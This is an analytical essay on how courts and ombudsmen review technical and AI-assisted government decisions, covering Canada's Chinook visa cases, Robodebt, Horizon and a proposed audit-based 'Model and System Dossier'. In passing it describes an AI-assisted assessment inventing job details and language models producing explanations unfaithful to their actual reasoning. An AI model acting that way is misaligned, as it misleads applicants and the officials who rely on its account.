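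Bazelon's worry applies to ombudsmen and regulators as well as judges. The argument for keeping them out of technical questions has four steps:

1. Someone needs expertise to judge whether a technical decision is correct.
2. The oversight body lacks that expertise.
3. Borrowing expertise from others does not cure the lack.
4. The body should therefore review only the procedure.

Many wrong decisions in technical fields are wrong for ordinary reasons. Wald looked at 36 major rules that her court reviewed in one year. The court upheld 19 in full. In the other 17 cases, the agency had misread the statute (seven), explained itself inadequately (six) or failed to consult properly (four). Similarly, the Australian job-seeker system treated "may" as "must", an error anyone could see. But some questions need an expert, such as whether a patient can safely leave a nursing facility. A case can contain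 both kinds of question, so a reviewer should separate them before deciding that the whole case is too technical.

Leventhal answered the claim that judges lack expertise by saying that they can acquire what they need. Peter Fraser did this in the Horizon litigation, but he had help from two experts, access to the engineers' records and a separate trial on the subject. A tribunal that hears several welfare cases a day cannot do the same, so Leventhal's answer works best for a few large cases that affect many people.

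Courts can also use experts, either the parties' witnesses or a neutral adviser. When experts disagree, a judge without their knowledge still has some basis for choosing between them, such as noticing that one ignored half the records or could not answer an obvious question. Such checks fail if all the experts share a mistaken assumption, or if they have not considered the point in dispute. In *Ethyl*, the main dissent relied on scientists in other government departments, who had criticised the EPA's first two health reports but had not commented on the third, which the EPA published with the final rule.

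The conclusion would not follow even if all three claims were true. A body that cannot answer an expert question can send it to someone who can, or require the agency to produce better evidence. A court that reviews only the procedure also risks what Leventhal called a "charade", approving a decision without knowing whether it makes sense. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's first Robodebt report had a similar effect.

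Procedural review can still be powerful when an agency cannot explain its decision. *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2022) describes a West Virginia woman with severe developmental disabilities whose Medicaid funding fell from $130,000 to $72,000 after a contractor started using a secret algorithm. She could no longer live in her family home. The judge found that the contractor had given no ascertainable standards and no individual reasons, which created an unacceptable risk of wrongly depriving her of support. He did not try to work out how much care she needed.

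A non-specialist body should decide questions of law, check the reasoning against the file, and refer any remaining expert question to someone qualified rather than guess at the answer. It should not treat good paperwork as proof that the answer is right.

### Canadian visa refusals and Chinook

Canada's Federal Court has recently had to decide how much attention to give to software. Visa officers at Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) use Chinook, a 2018 tool based on Microsoft Excel. One part displays an applicant's details in columns, and another offers ready-made reasons for refusal that the officer can adapt. IRCC says that Chinook contains no AI and does not recommend decisions, according to *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026).

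Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian, applied for a work permit to start a business installing lifts in Canada. An officer refused it, partly because his business plan forecast a first-year profit of more than C$540,000 without evidence of any clients. Haghshenas argued that a decision made with Chinook could not be reasonable until IRCC explained how machine learning affected the results.

The Federal Court (2023) dismissed his case. Justice Brown held that an officer had made the decision and that the court had to decide whether it was reasonable, "whether or not artificial intelligence was used". He accepted that AI had assembled some of the officer's material, which conflicts with IRCC's description of Chinook. But he thought the use of AI irrelevant, so he did not need to find out what the tool did.

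Fatemah Mehrara was more successful. She had studied chemical engineering and run a production workshop in Iran until the pandemic halted it, and she wanted to take a management degree in Canada before starting another. The officer refused her application because they could not see a "logical progression of studies and career". The Federal Court (2024) set the refusal aside because Mehrara had given detailed evidence on this point and the officer had not explained why it was unconvincing.

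Mehrara's lawyers also challenged the use of Chinook, using a 1,105-page affidavit from an immigration lawyer who researches the tool. They wanted the court to stop presuming that officers who used Chinook had considered all the evidence. Justice Battista refused and said it was speculative to claim that the tool had restricted the officer's discretion. The lawyers also argued that the record should have included the officer's working notes, the spreadsheet and any "risk indicators", but he held that he needed only Mehrara's evidence and the officer's reasons. *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on the legal blog Administrative Law Matters, notes his warning that systematically deleting material from Chinook was not best practice and could cause trouble for the government in a later case.

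Later applicants have also failed with general objections to the tool. Ana Juárez already had two degrees when she applied to study personal fitness training, and the officer found her career plan unclear. She pointed out that IRCC's file gave the same time for the officer's reasons and for the note that Chinook had been used. The Federal Court (2025) held that this did not show how long the officer had spent on her application. But Justice Grammond, who decided her case, had set aside refusals in two earlier Chinook cases. Karas and Asadi explain that the reasons in one were illogical boilerplate, while those in the other did not deal with the applicant's study plan. In the second case, Justice Grammond warned that a tool giving officers a truncated view of an application could lead to unreasonable decisions.

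The Canadian approach lets an applicant win by comparing the application with the reasons, without hiring an expert or seeing the software. It also avoids some of the harm caused by the English presumption that computers work correctly. A Canadian court presumes that the officer read everything, but an applicant can rebut this by pointing to important evidence that the reasons do not mention. Sub-postmasters had nothing similar they could use to challenge a false Horizon figure.

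This kind of review can also catch some failures of newer tools. Jagannathan's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* cites a Toronto Star report about a woman who was refused permanent residence after an AI-assisted assessment included made-up details of her job. A judge could find that mistake by reading her file.

But comparing reasons with evidence doesn't reveal why an error happened or who else it affected. Suppose Chinook cut off long study plans, so that officers wrongly refused 2,000 applicants for not explaining their choice of course. If 100 of them sued and won, each judge would correctly find that the officer had ignored the evidence. No judge would need to discover the fault in the display, and the other 1,900 refusals would stand.

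The approach also misses automated steps that leave no trace in the reasons. IRCC uses other software to sort applications before an officer opens them. An immigration lawyer told Jagannathan that applicants have no formal way to challenge how this software classifies them.

The number of immigration cases brought to the Federal Court rose from about 6,400 in 2020 to more than 28,000 in 2025, according to Global News' *Immigration lawyers say automation is partly driving a massive Federal Court backlog* (2026). Lawyers partly blame automation, while IRCC denies that technology is the cause. The figures don't establish the cause, but with this many cases, looking for a common fault one refusal at a time would take a lot of work.

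A future applicant who can show a breach of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making may have a better argument than general distrust of software. The directive requires most federal bodies to tell people when they use an automated system in a decision and to explain how the system works. It is not legally binding, but Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence In Public Decision-making* suggests that a breach could count against the reasonableness of a decision.

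### A dossier for every important AI system

Caputo wants courts to pay more attention to the software, but to rely on auditors to test it. Governments need complex expertise to solve complex problems, which makes it harder for courts, legislators and the public to hold them to account. Courts have responded by requiring fuller records and more procedure, which has made government slower without making it much easier to understand. For example, the EPA took three years to revise one limit on fine particles in the air, processing 700,000 comments and writing a 200-page explanation.

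He thinks that asking for reasons will not be enough for AI, because a language model can write a convincing explanation that has little to do with what produced the result. The Canadian approach has the same problem, since a tool that mentioned every piece of evidence in fluent prose could satisfy a judge who read only the application and the reasons.

Caputo would therefore require agencies to compile a Model and System Dossier for each AI system they rely on in making rules or deciding cases. For a tool that recommends whether to grant disability benefits, it would cover:

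- what the tool does, whether staff check every recommendation, and how often they reject one
- where the data came from and what is missing from it
- how often the tool errs, with separate figures for different groups and types of claim
- how testers tried to make it fail, what they found, and why the agency used it despite any weakness it could not fix
- how the agency will notice a decline in performance, for example when claims for a new illness start to arrive
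- what explanation the agency can recover for an individual result
- every change to the model or its data
- which officials are responsible for it
- what the supplier's contract allows the agency and outsiders to inspect

The level of detail would depend on the stakes, so a program that sorted incoming post would need very little. The Dossier would become part of the record that a court reviews, and a claimant could challenge its gaps. *Vermont Yankee* probably prevents judges from imposing this requirement themselves, so Congress would have to legislate.

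An accurate Dossier can become outdated as soon as the agency retrains the model. Caputo's second proposal is a trigger for "material" changes, which are those that significantly affect the results, the factors behind them or the people who lose out. A change in the model's basic design could also be material.

Suppose the disability tool approves 4,000 of 10,000 test claims. After retraining, it still approves 4,000, but it refuses 300 claims it used to approve and approves 300 it used to refuse. If 250 of the new refusals involve mental illness, the change is material even though the approval rate is the same.

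The agency would then have to update the Dossier, announce the change and explain its expected effect. Caputo intends this to be less work than a full public consultation. He also argues that if a new version effectively changes the rule the agency applies, the agency should follow the normal procedure for amending rules. The boundary between these two duties is somewhat unclear. He suggests setting numerical thresholds in advance, but an agency could stay below them by splitting a large change into several small ones. To prevent this, the agency should compare each new version with the last one it announced, as well as with the version it replaces.

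### A presumption that agencies have to earn

To meet the audit standards, an agency would have to complete the Dossier, test and monitor the system, and obtain independent confirmation that it had done so properly. A court would then presume that the technical parts of the agency's decision were reasonable, a presumption Caputo calls "deference to audit". Agencies that skipped these steps would face more sceptical review.

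Deference to audit combines parts of both judges' positions in *Ethyl*. Judges would check a procedure, as Bazelon wanted, but the procedure would include a substantive test by people able to do it. This is much safer than the English presumption about computers, because the agency would have to produce evidence of testing before the court deferred.

The presumption should not extend to questions of law, such as whether a statute allows income averaging, because *Loper Bright* leaves those to judges.

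A challenger could rebut the presumption with evidence of a specific flaw, but not by arguing that AI is untrustworthy in general. Suppose the disability agency's Dossier gives error rates by age and sex but not by illness. Lawyers for the claimants ask doctors to review 400 refused claims involving mental illness and 400 involving physical illness. The doctors find that 120 of the mental illness claims qualified for benefits, compared with 40 of the physical illness claims. This would be strong evidence of a flaw that the agency's tests had missed.

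Few claimants could pay doctors to read 800 files, however. Caputo would let courts order confidential disclosure to the challengers' experts, so that a supplier could not use trade secrecy to refuse access, but the challengers would still have to pay those experts. Without public funding or help from an official auditor, they might find the presumption very hard to rebut.

Caputo proposes several kinds of auditor. Agencies would have their own audit units, but he accepts that these might share the blind spots of the teams they check. Inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, would audit from outside. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation or a similar body could decide which tests were necessary, and a central office would examine the systems that most affect people's lives. All of them would need more technical staff. The Medicare inspector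 general's study would be a good model.

### When a court finds thousands of faulty decisions

A court that found a serious fault in the disability tool would have to decide what to do about the tool's past decisions. Setting them all aside could leave millions of people waiting while the agency redid their cases, including many whom the fault had not affected. Caputo generally prefers that courts send the matter back to the agency and leave the decisions in force during the repair. This is sensible for a procedural fault, such as a missing section of the Dossier. If the tool had systematically refused people who qualified, he thinks the court might have to set the decisions aside.

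Wald gives an example of a court setting aside too much. The US workplace safety agency had set exposure limits for 428 toxic substances in a single rule. An appeals court overturned all of them because the agency had not made a separate scientific case for each substance. The ruling left nearly half of the substances with no limit and returned the rest to standards from 1970. The judges' legal objection was reasonable, but overturning every limit removed protection from workers even where the agency's evidence might have been good enough.

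Courts can often choose a remedy in between. Suppose the disability tool approved 300,000 claims and refused 200,000, and its fault affected only the 20,000 refusals that involved mental illness. A court could set aside those 20,000, order the agency to decide them again without the tool, and leave the approvals alone. The agency would need records that identify the affected refusals, which is another reason for the Dossier. If it could not identify those refusals, it should have to re-examine all 200,000, since it caused the uncertainty.

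Caputo also suggests injunctions aimed at a particular fault. The court could bar the agency from using the tool for mental illness claims until the tool passed a new test, but allow its use for other claims. For an agency with deeper problems, the court could order outside audits or changes to how the agency buys software.

### Ritual, capture and the person in front of the court

The most obvious danger is that audits will become a formality. An agency could fill in every section of the Dossier, run only tests it knew it would pass, and still receive the presumption. The accounting firm that audited Facebook under the EU's Digital Services Act did something similar when it measured Meta against Meta's own definition of a prompt reply.

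Caputo recognises that his plan could simply add more procedure. He replies mainly that agencies can reuse an audit across many decisions, so he expects the cost of oversight to grow more slowly than the complexity of the systems. If it does not, he concedes, the Dossier will be "another sediment layer" and the proposal will have failed. He deserves credit for stating how his proposal could fail, but an inexpensive audit can still check little of substance. Courts should grant the presumption only if an independent auditor has checked a sample of actual decisions. Evidence from prospective benchmarking, in which staff decide a random share of cases without the tool, would strengthen the presumption.

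Auditors may also be too close to the people they check. Agencies can come to depend on a supplier that resists inspection, so Caputo would require audit rights in every contract. He also thinks a system too secret for anyone to evaluate should not decide people's rights. The harder problem is that if the central reviewer sat in the White House budget office, as Caputo suggests it might, the agency and its auditor would both answer to the president. *Slaughter* makes this more likely even for agencies that used to be independent. The Government Accountability Office would be a better choice for the most sensitive systems because it answers to Congress.

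A tool's average accuracy also does not show that it decided a particular person's case correctly, as Ruth Hall's refusal by a mostly accurate housing program illustrates. The presumption should therefore apply to the tool's general reliability and never to whether a particular claimant qualifies.

Caputo would keep individual appeals, and he wants agencies to use AI to write clearer refusal letters that tell people which evidence was missing and how to appeal. He also points out that correcting an algorithm improves every later case, while correcting one of thousands of human officials may not improve even that official's next decision. But the algorithm will be corrected only if someone tells the engineers why appeals succeed, which did not happen when tribunal members ruled against Robodebt.

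### Giving generalists better tools

Caputo's most ambitious suggestion is that AI could let generalist judges review the substance of technical decisions again. Judges could ask plain-language questions about a huge record and find out which assumptions a conclusion depended on. In *Ethyl*, a judge could have asked which studies first appeared in the EPA's third health report and which of its conclusions relied on them. Bazelon complained that the court had to reconstruct the EPA's procedure by inference, and a tool that gave page references would have made that reconstruction much easier.

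AI could also help to examine automated decisions directly. Interpretability researchers, who study how a model's internal workings produce its outputs, may be able to tell whether the model actually considered the evidence mentioned in its explanation, a check nobody can make on a human official. One AI system could review every decision another makes, whereas human auditors have to rely on samples. Caputo calls this part of his argument speculative and accepts that AI reviewers might introduce their own errors.

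A judge who asks AI whether a pollution model is sound is still relying on outside expertise, from a source that neither side chose or cross-examined. AI is safest to use when the judge can check the answer, such as when it finds a contradiction between two passages or recalculates a figure. If the answer assesses the science, the judge should show it to both sides and let them respond, as with any neutral expert's report.

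In September 2025 the Canadian Federal Court published interim principles under which it will not use AI to make judgments without first consulting the public, according to Mondaq. The court could reasonably start by consulting on tools that search the record, which would help judges test an agency's reasoning without deciding the case for them.
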